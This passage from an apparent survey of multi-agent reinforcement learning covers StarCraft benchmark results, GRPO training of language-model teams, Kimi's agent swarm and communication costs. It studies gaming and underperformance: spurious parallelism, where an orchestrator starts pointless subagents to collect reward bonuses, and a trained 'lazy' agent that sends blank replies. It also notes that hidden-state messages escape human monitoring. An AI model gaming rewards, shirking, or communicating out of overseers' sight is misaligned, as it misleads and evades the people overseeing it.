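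The win rates depend heavily on who ran the test, as two of the hard maps show. The 2020 column comes from Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the 2021 column from Yu, Velu and colleagues, and the 2026 column from *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes a new method and uses the older ones for comparison:

| Map | Method | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor (6 units against 24) | IPPO | 80% | 98% | – |
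| | MAPPO | 0% | 100% | 55% |
| | QMIX | – | 84% | 48% |
| 6h_vs_8z (6 units against 8) | IPPO | 60% | 84% | – |
| | MAPPO | 9% | 88% | 71% |
| | QMIX | – | 9% | 59% |

MAPPO's win rate on the corridor map went from 0% to 100% and then to 55%, so differences in tuning, implementation and length of training can matter more than the choice of method. The new method in *MAGIC* won 83% of its games on this map, well above the paper's own MAPPO result but below what MAPPO and IPPO reached in 2021.

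It is not entirely clear why independent PPO works so well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that clipping reduces non-stationarity by preventing each agent from changing its behaviour much before its teammates gather new experience. Without clipping, the method did poorly on all six maps they tried, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. These results show that clipping matters, but they do not establish that it helps by reducing non-stationarity.

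They also suggest that these battles may lack the climbing game's trap. Units act over many steps, so they can coordinate one after another, for example by joining an attack a teammate has already begun. Good results on SMAC are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on tasks where several agents have to commit at the same moment.

The independent agents in both PPO studies were not fully independent, because similar agents shared one network and so learned from each other's experience. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes independent PPO as a surprisingly strong baseline, especially for agents that share a network and have similar roles.

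A central critic seems to help more in large teams with important hidden information. Yu, Velu and colleagues also tested Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.0 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.9. With five, IPPO fell to 20.8 while MAPPO still scored 23.0. But a central critic can be a disadvantage. In *TABX* (2026), a newer battle simulator, IPPO did better than MAPPO in three scenarios.

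### Why SMACv2 replaced SMAC

SMAC's battles begin with the same units each time, in nearly the same situation. In 2023, Ellis and colleagues found that agents could do well on many maps while ignoring what they saw, according to *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026). Such agents can follow a memorised sequence of moves because the battles vary so little.

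Ellis and colleagues therefore designed SMACv2, which varies the units' starting positions and types. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one scenario in which each of the five units on either side has a 45% chance of being a Marine, a 45% chance of being a Marauder and a 10% chance of being a Medivac, which heals others. A fixed sequence of moves no longer works, because agents have to respond to the units they are given.

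Researchers still use both versions, and SMACv2 remains difficult. In *MAGIC*, MAPPO won an average of 78% of its games across five of the older maps but 48% on a SMACv2 map. QMIX fell from 70% to 37%, and the paper's new method from 90% to 67%. QMIX is also still used to generate training data, as in *MASTARS* (November 2026), where another method learns from SMACv2 games produced with QMIX.

It is less certain that SMACv2 makes agents depend more on what their teammates know. Tessera and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO agents in 37 scenarios, including some from SMAX, a simplified imitation of SMAC. They measured whether one agent's history helped predict a teammate's action once the teammate's own history was taken into account. It did in six of nine scenarios based on the old maps and two of three based on SMACv2. The share is the same, but three scenarios are too few to conclude that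 the redesign failed.

Tessera and colleagues also compared agents with and without memory. Memory significantly improved results in only 16 of the 37 scenarios, including all 12 SMAX scenarios but none of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts. Memory might still be useful in the other scenarios, because the agents may have failed to learn how to use it. In Hanabi, where past hints clearly matter, they also found no significant benefit, which they attribute to the learning methods.

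## Training teams of language models by reinforcement learning

The small networks in the StarCraft battles choose from a short list of actions and can practise on a huge number of simulated games that take little compute. Language models have neither advantage. Researchers who train teams of them still use a shared reward and separate histories, but have changed how the agents learn from the reward.

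### A whole text as one action

Amato describes the usual way of treating such a team as a Dec-POMDP. An agent's observation is its prompt, its action is the complete reply it writes, and the horizon is the maximum number of turns in the conversation. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 500 tokens, compared with a cook's six actions. That is too many for a network to output a value for each, as QMIX does for a unit's actions, or for COMA to average over all the alternatives to a reply.

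A central critic that estimates one value for the whole situation avoids this problem. But it may be another large model to store and train, and *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes central critics as resource-intensive and unstable at this scale. In the same paper, agents' actions take different lengths of time, so each agent picks its next action when it finishes one, while its teammates continue theirs.

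Training a team also takes a lot of computation. If two agents write three replies each and the team makes eight attempts at a task, the models write 48 replies to learn from that task. A single agent that answers in one reply of the same length could make 48 attempts with the same computation. To compare a trained team fairly with a trained single agent, researchers therefore have to match the computation for both training and use.

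The agents are often copies of one model with different prompts, and that model can already fill every role to some extent. Many projects train it to imitate successful runs before they start reinforcement learning. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) used 4,470 such examples, favouring runs that had recovered from a tool failure, followed by a short phase of reinforcement learning.

### How GRPO scores attempts against each other

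*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek's R1 model made popular, replaces the critic with a comparison between attempts at the same task. For an agent that uses tools, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version that works like this:

1. The model makes several complete attempts at one task.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
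3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with the same clipping as in PPO.
5. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a fixed reference version, usually the one it started from.

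For attempt i with score rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If six are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of only 0.58. A correct attempt therefore gets a larger advantage on a hard task than on an easy one.

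If all eight attempts at a task get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* therefore dropped questions that a model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. It also dropped those the model had never answered correctly, which may have had no usable answer. This left 3,742 questions.

GRPO assigns credit to an attempt as a whole, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. In a team, one agent's entire contribution can be such a detour. *DecArena* (2026) applies GRPO to complete team runs, so every decision in a better-than-average run gets a positive signal, whichever agent made it.

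### Agents that see different prompts

GRPO's comparison is fair when all the attempts answer the same prompt, but in a team this usually holds only for the first agent to act. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a team in which a rewriter turns a question into search queries, a reranker selects the useful results and an answerer writes the answer. The rewriter starts from the same question every time, but the reranker receives different results depending on the rewriter's queries. A reranker can therefore score lower for a good selection from poor results than for a bad selection from excellent ones.

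Liu and colleagues' *multi-agent GRPO* (MAGRPO) leaves this unevenness in place. According to *MAS-OPD* (2026), it runs the whole team several times on the same task. For each turn of each run, it adds up the team's rewards from that turn to the end and subtracts the average for the group of runs. All the agents use the result as their advantage for that turn. Amato identifies the update as Peshkin and colleagues' older decentralised policy gradient with the group average as its baseline.

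Uneven prompts make such an update noisier but don't bias it, because a lucky prompt is as likely to precede a poor reply as a good one. The noise can be large when the group contains only a few runs, and the shared advantage adds the usual noise of a team reward.

AT-GRPO, from *Stronger-MAS* (2025), removes the unevenness by comparing only replies from the same agent at the same turn of the same run. The agent writes several candidate replies to one prompt, and a program scores them for the comparison. The team then continues from one of them.

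If a coder writes a sound program and a tester adds weak tests in one run, while in another the program is broken but the tests are excellent, comparing the two final scores would favour the weak tests. Under AT-GRPO, the tester writes several sets of tests for the same program, so the coder's work can't explain differences between the sets. AT-GRPO also combines the team's reward with a local reward for the agent's own contribution.

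Generating eight candidate replies at every turn of one conversation produces as many replies as running eight complete conversations, so this method doesn't necessarily take more compute. But it requires scoring each reply before the conversation is over, which is easy for a program with tests and much harder for a search query whose usefulness is clear only from the final answer.

*MAS-OPD* uses three versions of the same coder–tester team as controls: untrained, trained with MAGRPO and trained with plain GRPO. Because the workflow stays the same, any difference in their results must come from the training. These controls can show whether one training method is better than another, but not whether the team beats a single agent with the same training.

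When no program can score the result of a task, such as writing an essay, a judge can compare two results and pick the better one. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) found that training on these judgements worked when the judge and the agents were all decentralised or all centralised, but did poorly in most domains when a central judge assessed decentralised agents. A central judge can prefer a result that decentralised agents had no way to produce. For example, it might mark down two chapters for repeating each other although neither writer had seen the other's chapter.

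### Kimi's agent swarm

In MAGRPO, people decide beforehand which agents take part. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, to decide when to create subagents and what work to give them. Among the work that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys, Kimi K2.5 is the only publicly documented industrial case of an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning.

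Moonshot's method, *parallel-agent reinforcement learning*, trains only the orchestrator. As the Kimi Team explains in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like any other outside information. The orchestrator therefore doesn't have to adapt to teammates that are learning at the same time, and the algorithm doesn't have to work out which subagent deserves credit for a correct answer. To save computation, the team trained the orchestrator with small subagents first and larger ones later.

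The reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × (bonus for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The first bonus is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Suppose that early in training it solves 40% of tasks alone but only 30% with subagents, because it still splits tasks badly. If the reward depends only on the result, working alone brings a higher average reward, so the orchestrator delegates less and less and never gets the practice it needs. A bonus of 0.2 for delegating would raise the average reward with subagents from 0.3 to 0.5, above the 0.4 for working alone.

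This creates an incentive to start many subagents with pointless jobs, which the Kimi Team calls *spurious parallelism*. The second bonus counters it by rewarding subtasks that subagents finish. An orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks, so the better safeguard is probably that λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training. The reward then depends only on the result, and the orchestrator in the example would keep delegating only if it had learned to solve more than 40% of tasks by delegating.

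Moonshot also limits the length of a run by its *critical steps*, the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. Dividing the same work into 20, 21 and 21 steps reduces the count to 22. The training tasks, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files, were hard for one agent to finish within its step limits, but the prompts never told the model to work in parallel.

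The *Orchestration Traces* survey describes critical steps as a penalty on fake parallelism, but the penalty is weak. A hundred subagents with 21 steps each would also count as 22 critical steps, although the team would have taken 2,101 steps in total. A pointless subagent adds nothing to the count unless it is the slowest in its group, so the measure rewards speed but not saving tokens.

During training, accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel both rose. The orchestrator evidently avoided serial collapse, but these curves can't separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the step limits or the choice of tasks.

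### The swarm against a single agent

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with K2.5 working alone on three tests. BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web, WideSearch questions require long lists of items, and the third test is Moonshot's own collection of very large tasks.

| Test | One agent | Swarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
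| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, the single agent scored 74.9% when software discarded its accumulated history each time the context became too long, which cut the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. On WideSearch, the single agent had no memory management, and any task that overflowed its context window counted as failed. Moonshot designed the third test to reward dividing the work.

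The team and the single agent had unequal budgets. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement. Because these limits apply to each agent, the team as a whole could use far more tokens than one agent. Their training is also hard to call equal. Both modes use K2.5, but the model had extra training in delegating, on tasks chosen because a single agent would struggle with them. A fair comparison would give the single agent as much extra training in working alone.

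The evidence that the swarm saves time is more direct. On WideSearch, its advantage over the single agent grew with the target score. The swarm took a third of the single agent's time to reach a score of 30% (0.6 against 1.8 times a reference value) and a little under a quarter to reach 70% (1.6 against 7.0).

Later Kimi models have made the swarm's advantage on BrowseComp look smaller:

| Model | One agent | Swarm |
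| --- | --- | --- |
| K2.5 (January 2026) | 60.6%, or 74.9% with its history discarded when too long | 78.4% |
| K2.6 (April 2026) | 83.2% with its history discarded when too long | 86.3% |
| K3 (July 2026) | 90.4% with no context management | – |

The K2.6 swarm can have up to 300 subagents instead of 100, yet it led a single K2.6 agent by only 3.1 points. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* reports that the single agent scored 80.8% on WideSearch, more than the K2.5 swarm, though the single agent now had help with its context. K3's million-token context window is about four times as long as its predecessors', and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that one agent using that window did better on BrowseComp than either earlier swarm. K3 is a stronger model in other ways too, so the longer window may account for only part of the improvement. Still, the trend fits the idea that much of a swarm's benefit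 comes from fresh contexts.

Moonshot still offers the swarm as a product, which now runs on K3 with up to 300 subagents and no predefined roles, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*. The abstract of the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks but does not mention the parallel-agent method. The newest model, K3.1 Pro from October 2026, is K3 with much more of this broad training, across hundreds of domains, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

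### Making delegation cost something

An orchestrator that readily creates subagents doesn't necessarily finish sooner. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many subagents each model ran at once, and how much time this saved compared with running the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The paper concludes that the time saved depends on how well the orchestrator arranges the work, including whether it avoids unnecessary waiting and repeated jobs. Because the models differ in many ways besides their training as orchestrators, the result doesn't show that Moonshot's bonuses caused needless delegation.

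*E³-Orch* (2026) applies a more direct remedy by penalising the orchestrator for the cost of a run. It also trains only the orchestrator, rewarding it for the quality of the result and for complete plans that the subagents can carry out. During training, the algorithm branches a run at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the alternatives, much as AT-GRPO compares candidate replies.

*History Matters* (2026) likewise treats delegation as a trade-off between capability and cost, where calling a stronger agent costs more. If a success is worth 1 and a subagent raises the chance of success from 60% to 70%, delegation raises the expected reward only when it costs less than 0.1. Moonshot's bonuses disappear by the end of training, but a cost term can stay in the reward to discourage pointless delegation. However, someone has to decide how much a token is worth compared with a correct answer.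 If the penalty is too high early in training, when the orchestrator still delegates badly, it can bring back serial collapse.

### Lazy agents

The lazy agents of 2017 were small networks that stopped attempting the task because their attempts lowered the team's score. Language models can instead become lazy because two copies of the same model can do each other's work, so one may solve the task while the other contributes nothing. If the two share an advantage, training then reinforces the idle agent's behaviour as well as the working agent's.

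*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined ReMA, a system that Wan and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. ReMA has a "meta-thinking" agent that plans and supervises, and a reasoning agent that is supposed to carry out the steps. The paper found that after training, the reasoning agent often sent blank replies in the middle of a problem, which left the work to its partner and led to wrong answers.

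The paper measures laziness by blocking the model's attention to one of an agent's steps and checking how much the model's predictions for the following text change. A small change means the step had little influence. In the trained team, the reasoning agent had much less influence than its partner, and the imbalance was greater than in the same team before training, so training had made the agent lazier. Low influence isn't always a sign of laziness, though, and blank replies are clearer evidence. A checker that correctly approves a good solution may barely change what follows, but it is still useful when a solution is wrong.

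The simplest remedy was to prompt the agents to give substantial replies. This narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy from 74.4% to 75.0%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. The comparison is between two versions of a trained team, so it does not show how either would perform against a single agent with the same training and budget.

Local rewards, as in AT-GRPO, address the cause more directly because an agent can't earn all its credit through its partner. They work only if they measure something useful, since a reward for long replies would just produce long replies. Moonshot's approach trains only the orchestrator, so the subagents can't learn this kind of laziness, but they also can't learn to work better with the orchestrator.

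A lazy agent can easily go unnoticed when researchers compare a trained team only with the same team before training, because the team's score still rises if the other agent learns to solve the problems alone. Researchers would need to compare the team with a single agent that has had the same training to see that the lazy agent adds computation without improving the score.

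## What messages cost and how agents learn to send fewer

A message is worth sending only if it changes what the receiver does and that change helps the team by more than the message costs. A small example shows how few messages a team may need.

### Two doors

One agent sees which of two doors is correct, and another has to open it. The left door is correct 90% of the time. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 1, and each message subtracts c from the reward.

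| Rule | Expected reward | c = 0.05 | c = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never send, always open the left door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Always send | 1 − c | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Send only when the right-hand door is correct | 1 − 0.1c | 0.995 | 0.97 |

With the last rule, the team opens the correct door every time but sends a message in only one game out of ten, because the receiver opens the left door when it gets no message. This rule beats "always send" whenever the message cost c is above zero, and it beats "never send" whenever c is below 1.

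Silence can stand for "left door" only if both agents know the rule and the link is reliable. A receiver that gets no message can't tell whether the left door is correct or the link has failed. If one message in five fails to arrive, the team opens the wrong door in 2% of games.

### When a message pays for itself

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) adds messages like these to the Dec-POMDP. The resulting model, the *Dec-POMDP-Com*, has a set of possible messages and a cost for each. One is the null message, which means staying silent and has zero cost. Each agent needs one policy for its actions and another for its messages. The cost can represent bandwidth, the work of composing a message or the risk of informing a competitor. Researchers still use the model. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) proves that it is equivalent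 to a newer model in which agents sometimes cannot communicate at all.

Pynadath and Tambe used a similar model to examine how agents should announce that the team has reached its goal. In one older system, an agent always made the announcement as soon as it knew. Another system, STEAM, sent a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that some teammates have not noticed, C_mt is the cost of their carrying on for nothing, and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose one of several robots finds the object they are all looking for. If there is a 30% chance that the others don't know and their wasted searching would cost 10, the message is worth sending if it costs less than 3.

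STEAM's rule gives the right answer for the two doors, but it uses only two numbers to represent everything that might happen next. An exact calculation has to go through every possible sequence of states and observations, and there are about 100 million of these with ten states, four combined observations and five steps. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM sends too many messages in a significant range of settings.

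Agents also have to decide what to put in a message. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if the agents' combined observations reveal the full state and every message costs the same, no language does better than reporting observations. Two robots trying to meet should therefore send each other their exact positions. If longer messages cost more, the robots may do better to send one coordinate, or the distance to a landmark they both know.

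*Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) has the agents work separately between messages. This turns the team's problem into several single-agent problems, which are much easier to solve.

### Learning a language from scratch

The agents in these planning models know from the start what each message means, but agents that learn to communicate have to develop the meanings together. Foerster, Assael and colleagues point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that a useful message brings a reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it. In the door game, an untrained receiver ignores the messages, so the sender gets the same average reward whatever it sends and can't learn which messages are useful.

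"Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compared two methods. *Reinforced inter-agent learning* (RIAL) treats messages as extra actions and learns their values by trial and error. *Differentiable inter-agent learning* (DIAL) connects the sender's network directly to the receiver's during training and passes each message between them as a number. The algorithm can then calculate how a small change in that number would have affected the receiver's error. This information, the *gradient*, passes back through the message to the sender, which learns whether to raise or lower the number.

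In the DIAL experiments, the channel carries only bits after training, when a positive number becomes 1 and any other number becomes 0. To prepare for this, DIAL adds random noise to each number during training and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The noise makes middle values hard to tell apart, so the sender learns to use extreme ones.

One test was a riddle in which prisoners enter a room one at a time and can communicate only by leaving a light on or off. They go free if one correctly announces that everybody has visited the room. Both methods found the best strategy with three agents, but with four, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that could not communicate.

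In another test, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to work out the other's digit from four one-bit messages. The DIAL agents developed a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn. But DIAL needs gradients to pass between agents during training, which doesn't happen when robots learn over a real radio link.

### Choosing whom to listen to

CommNet, which *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016) introduced, lets agents share much richer messages. Each agent's network turns its observation into a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it also uses to choose its action. With J agents, agent j receives the average of the others' hidden states:

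c_j = (sum of the other agents' hidden states) / (J − 1)

The agent updates its hidden state by combining it with this average. The agents can repeat the exchange several times before they act. The training error passes back through the messages (*Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, 2023), so senders get the same kind of feedback as in DIAL.

Averaging messages gives each one the same weight, regardless of relevance. In *TarMAC* (2018), each message comes with a *signature*, a short list of numbers describing what it is about. The receiver produces a *query* describing what it needs, compares it with every signature and gives more weight to messages that match. If three messages have matching scores of 2, 0 and 0, the usual formula gives them weights of 79%, 11% and 11%. In one of the paper's examples, four agents had to find coloured areas of an image.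 When agent 4 was on a red area, the two agents looking for red gave its messages the most weight.

This helps the receiver, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of messages. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that CommNet and TarMAC expect a message from every other agent. In that paper's versions, a CommNet message has 64 numbers and a TarMAC message has 48. At 32 bits per number, that is 2,048 and 1,536 bits, compared with the one bit per step that agents sent in the digit game. G2ANet goes further than TarMAC because, according to *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), it first decides whether communication should occur and only then weighs the messages.

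### Learning to stay silent

IC3Net adds a *gate* to CommNet that lets each agent learn when to send messages. But Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Communication from Policy* that the gate stayed open in fully cooperative tasks. Agents have no reason to stop sending messages if the reward doesn't penalise them for it.

Other methods set a condition for sending messages or limit how many agents can send them. Gated-ACML uses differences in estimated return to decide whether a message is worth sending. SchedNet lets only some agents transmit at each step, which suits robots that share a radio channel. In *event-triggered* schemes, agents transmit only when something important changes. These schemes are closest to the rule for the two doors and have the same weakness, because silence can mean either "nothing new" or "no connection".

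### Making messages smaller

It is hard to compare these methods because each saves something different. Canesse and colleagues therefore set a single limit, β, on what an agent may send per time step:

σ × k × d ≤ β

Here σ is the share of the team that receives an agent's message, k is the number of rounds per step and d is the number of values in a message. With β = 16, an agent can send 16 values to everyone once, 8 values to everyone twice, or 32 values to half the team once.

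They tested several methods at limits from 64 down to 1, including their own, SLIM. In Predator-Prey, agents with a narrow view search for prey that stays still. In Traffic Junction, cars that cannot see each other have to cross without colliding. The results at the most generous limit, averaged over four training runs, were as follows:

| Method | Steps to catch the prey, medium | Success at the junction, easy | Success at the junction, medium |
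| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommNet | 24.8 | 31.2% | 77.0% |
| IC3Net | 20.1 | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| TarMAC | 17.9 | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| CommFormer | 14.1 | 84.5% | 96.0% |
| SLIM | 12.6 | 99.3% | 97.2% |

As the limit tightened, most of the older methods got much worse, while SLIM's performance fell only slightly at the junction. This is partly because CommNet and similar methods use one hidden state both as the message and for choosing actions. Cutting that state from 64 values to 4 shrinks the message but also leaves the agent less capacity for choosing actions. SLIM keeps a separate internal representation of 128 values and compresses only the message. Some of the harm that smaller messages seemed to cause in earlier experiments may therefore have come from making the agents worse at choosing actions.

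The comparison has weaknesses. CommNet did far worse on the easy junction than on the medium one, and its results varied widely between runs, which suggests unreliable training rather than a lack of bandwidth. β also counts values, not bits, and excludes delays and lost messages.

Another approach is the *information bottleneck*, which penalises a message during training for the amount of information it carries. In *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), agents draw each value in a message from a bell curve. The penalty depends on how far this curve is from a fixed curve centred on zero, which conveys nothing. If both curves have a spread of 1, a value with mean μ adds μ²/2 to the penalty. A mean of 4 therefore adds four times as much as a mean of 2, and agents learn to use large values only for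 important information.

They compared their method, BVME, with GACG, the method it builds on, in two of the StarCraft battles. Message size is given as a percentage of the size of an agent's observation.

| Method | Message size | Win rate, 3s5z | Win rate, 8m_vs_9m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GACG | 30% | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| BVME | 10% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| BVME | 7.5% | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| BVME | 5% | 91.6% | 84.1% |

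BVME teams won slightly more often than GACG teams, with messages 83% smaller. This doesn't show that less communication is better, because the two methods also differ in other ways. The gains are also about as large as the differences Duan and colleagues got by changing BVME's settings. The messages may not have mattered much on these older maps, where agents can often do well while ignoring what they see. BVME's win over GACG on a map from SMACv2 is more convincing.

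Message size mattered more when each agent had few links. When all agents could communicate with each other, BVME raised the win rate by 2 percentage points on one map and not at all on the other. In sparsely connected teams, the gain was 5 to 10 points on small maps. An agent with only two links can't piece together what it needs from several poor messages, as an agent with many links can.

*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) combines an information bottleneck with a gate and a fixed set of possible messages. It reports 181.8% better performance than agents that don't communicate, and a 71.4% reduction in bandwidth. The reduction must be relative to some other system, because agents that don't communicate use no bandwidth. The two figures therefore don't show how much performance the agents lose by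 using less bandwidth.

### Checking that anyone listens

A team that sends messages and does well may still not be using them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, where messages are related to what the sender sees or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does. They trained agents on simple games and found signalling without listening, where messages revealed what the sender was about to do but had no effect on the other agent. This can happen as a by-product of how the sender's network works.

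Measuring the correlation between messages and the receiver's actions is not enough either. Suppose an agent always announces its move truthfully, the payoffs change at random in every game, and the receiver always picks the best reply. The receiver depends completely on the message, but the best reply to "move 1" varies with the payoffs, so over many games the message and the reply look unrelated.

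Lowe and colleagues measure the *causal influence of communication*. They hold the situation fixed, change the message, and check how much the receiver's action probabilities change. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for positive listening.

A receiver can also react to messages in ways that don't help, so it makes sense to measure the reward as well. Blanking a trained team's messages exaggerates their value, because the agents never learned to manage without them. It is fairer to compare the team with one trained without a channel. The same applies to language-model teams, where a long and sensible discussion may have no influence on the final answer.

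### What language-model agents pay for

In a language-model team, the number of messages depends on who may write to whom. The table counts one round in a team of n, including the orchestrator if there is one:

| Arrangement | Messages | 5 agents | 20 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain, each agent writes to the next | n − 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Orchestrator sends instructions and gets reports | 2(n − 1) | 8 | 38 |
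| Ring, each agent writes to two neighbours | 2n | 10 | 40 |
| Peers, each agent writes to every other | n(n − 1) | 20 | 380 |

Peers that post to a shared channel write only n messages, but the number of readings is still n(n − 1).

Li, who also measured what teams save by merging into one agent with skills, gives a formula for the cost of coordination over T rounds:

C = |y₁| + |y₂| + … + |y_T| + T × c_sync

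|y_t| is the length of the message in round t, and c_sync is a charge for synchronising the agents in each round. To add the two, one has to convert waiting time and tokens into a common unit, such as money.

Combining messages can reduce the total in the formula because c_sync is counted once per message. If an agent has ten findings of 100 tokens each and c_sync is equivalent to 50 tokens, sending them separately uses the equivalent of 1,500 tokens, while sending them together uses 1,050. However, combining them delays the first finding, which matters if it would have stopped teammates from doing useless work.

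Reading is missing from the formula, although it can cost far more than writing. In the procedure that Li describes, each agent works from the entire shared history, and its reply becomes part of that history. If the task description has x tokens and each message has m, the agents read a total of

T × x + m × T(T − 1)/2

tokens. With a task of 1,000 tokens and messages of 300, ten rounds involve writing 3,000 tokens and reading 23,500. Twenty rounds involve writing 6,000 and reading 77,000, so doubling the rounds more than triples the reading. A single agent that calls the model as often also rereads its own history, and providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed. The extra cost of a team therefore depends on how many separate histories its agents build up and how much these overlap.

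### Cutting links

Removing links between agents can save tokens. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* mentions research showing that the pattern of links strongly affects a team's performance, and newer work on learning a suitable pattern for each task. AgentDropout, a 2025 method, learns which agents and links contribute least in each round of discussion and removes them.

A sparse pattern uses fewer messages per round but may need more rounds. Twenty agents in a ring send 40 messages per round instead of 380, but a fact may take ten rounds to reach the agent on the opposite side. A fixed pattern also fails when the agents that need to communicate keep changing. Canesse and colleagues left the sparse version of CommFormer out of the junction test because a car needs to communicate with whichever cars are at the intersection. Duan and colleagues' results suggest another risk, that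 each remaining message matters more. Their agents were small neural networks, so it is uncertain how far this applies to language models.

### What summaries lose

If every agent in the ring rewrites a fact before passing it on and has a 95% chance of keeping it, the fact survives ten steps only 60% of the time. Orchestrated teams have fewer steps, but they depend on summaries too.

A subagent has to write its report before it knows what the orchestrator will need. Suppose the report keeps a random 90% of the facts in the subagent's history, and the orchestrator needs three facts from that history. The report will contain all three about 73% of the time. If another agent then summarises the report and again keeps a random 90% of the facts, the chance that all three remain falls to about 53%.

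This is the handoff loss that Anchan and Sen weigh against the harm of a long context. A summary can also fail by replacing facts with conclusions, such as the estimates in Chu and Shen's connector example.

Agents can avoid some of this loss by saving the full record and sending a short summary that says where to find it. If the record has 5,000 tokens, the summary has 300 and the receiver needs the record one time in ten, the receiver reads 800 tokens on average instead of 5,000. But the receiver has to notice when the summary is missing something. If a report doesn't mention a test, the test may have passed or the subagent may never have run it. As with the two doors, leaving something out is safe only if both agents know what the omission means.

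### Sending internal states instead of text

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called hidden states, computes with them, and converts the result back into text one token at a time. When one model sends text to another, the message leaves out much of what the first model computed, and the second has to process the text from the beginning. CommNet's small agents avoided this by exchanging hidden states, and researchers have begun to do something similar with language models.

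Two methods from 2025 use the *key-value cache*, the numbers a model stores for every token so it doesn't have to process earlier text again. Cache-to-Cache trains an additional network to translate one model's cache into a form another model can use. LatentMAS needs no extra training. Its agents reason in hidden states and hand over their caches without writing out the intermediate text.

Messages of this kind save tokens and time, but they need much more bandwidth. In a model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer for every token, the cache for a 1,000-token message takes up about 131 megabytes, while the text takes up about 4 kilobytes. Sending the cache is manageable between chips in one data centre but impractical over a weak radio link. The agents also need access to each other's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide.

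People also can't read messages made of internal states. Lowe and colleagues argued in 2019 that understanding what agents tell each other may be essential for monitoring them and detecting faults. People can search text messages for where a mistake began, even if the text doesn't fully reflect what the model computed. With internal states, they would have to rely on tests like causal influence, which can show that a message changed the receiver's behaviour but not what the message meant.

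## How mistakes spread through a team or are caught

Agents can pass on mistakes as easily as facts, and if each agent builds on the work of the one before, a single error can spoil the final result. A team can guard against this by having several agents answer the same question separately, so that a majority can outvote one agent's error.

### Five voters and five steps

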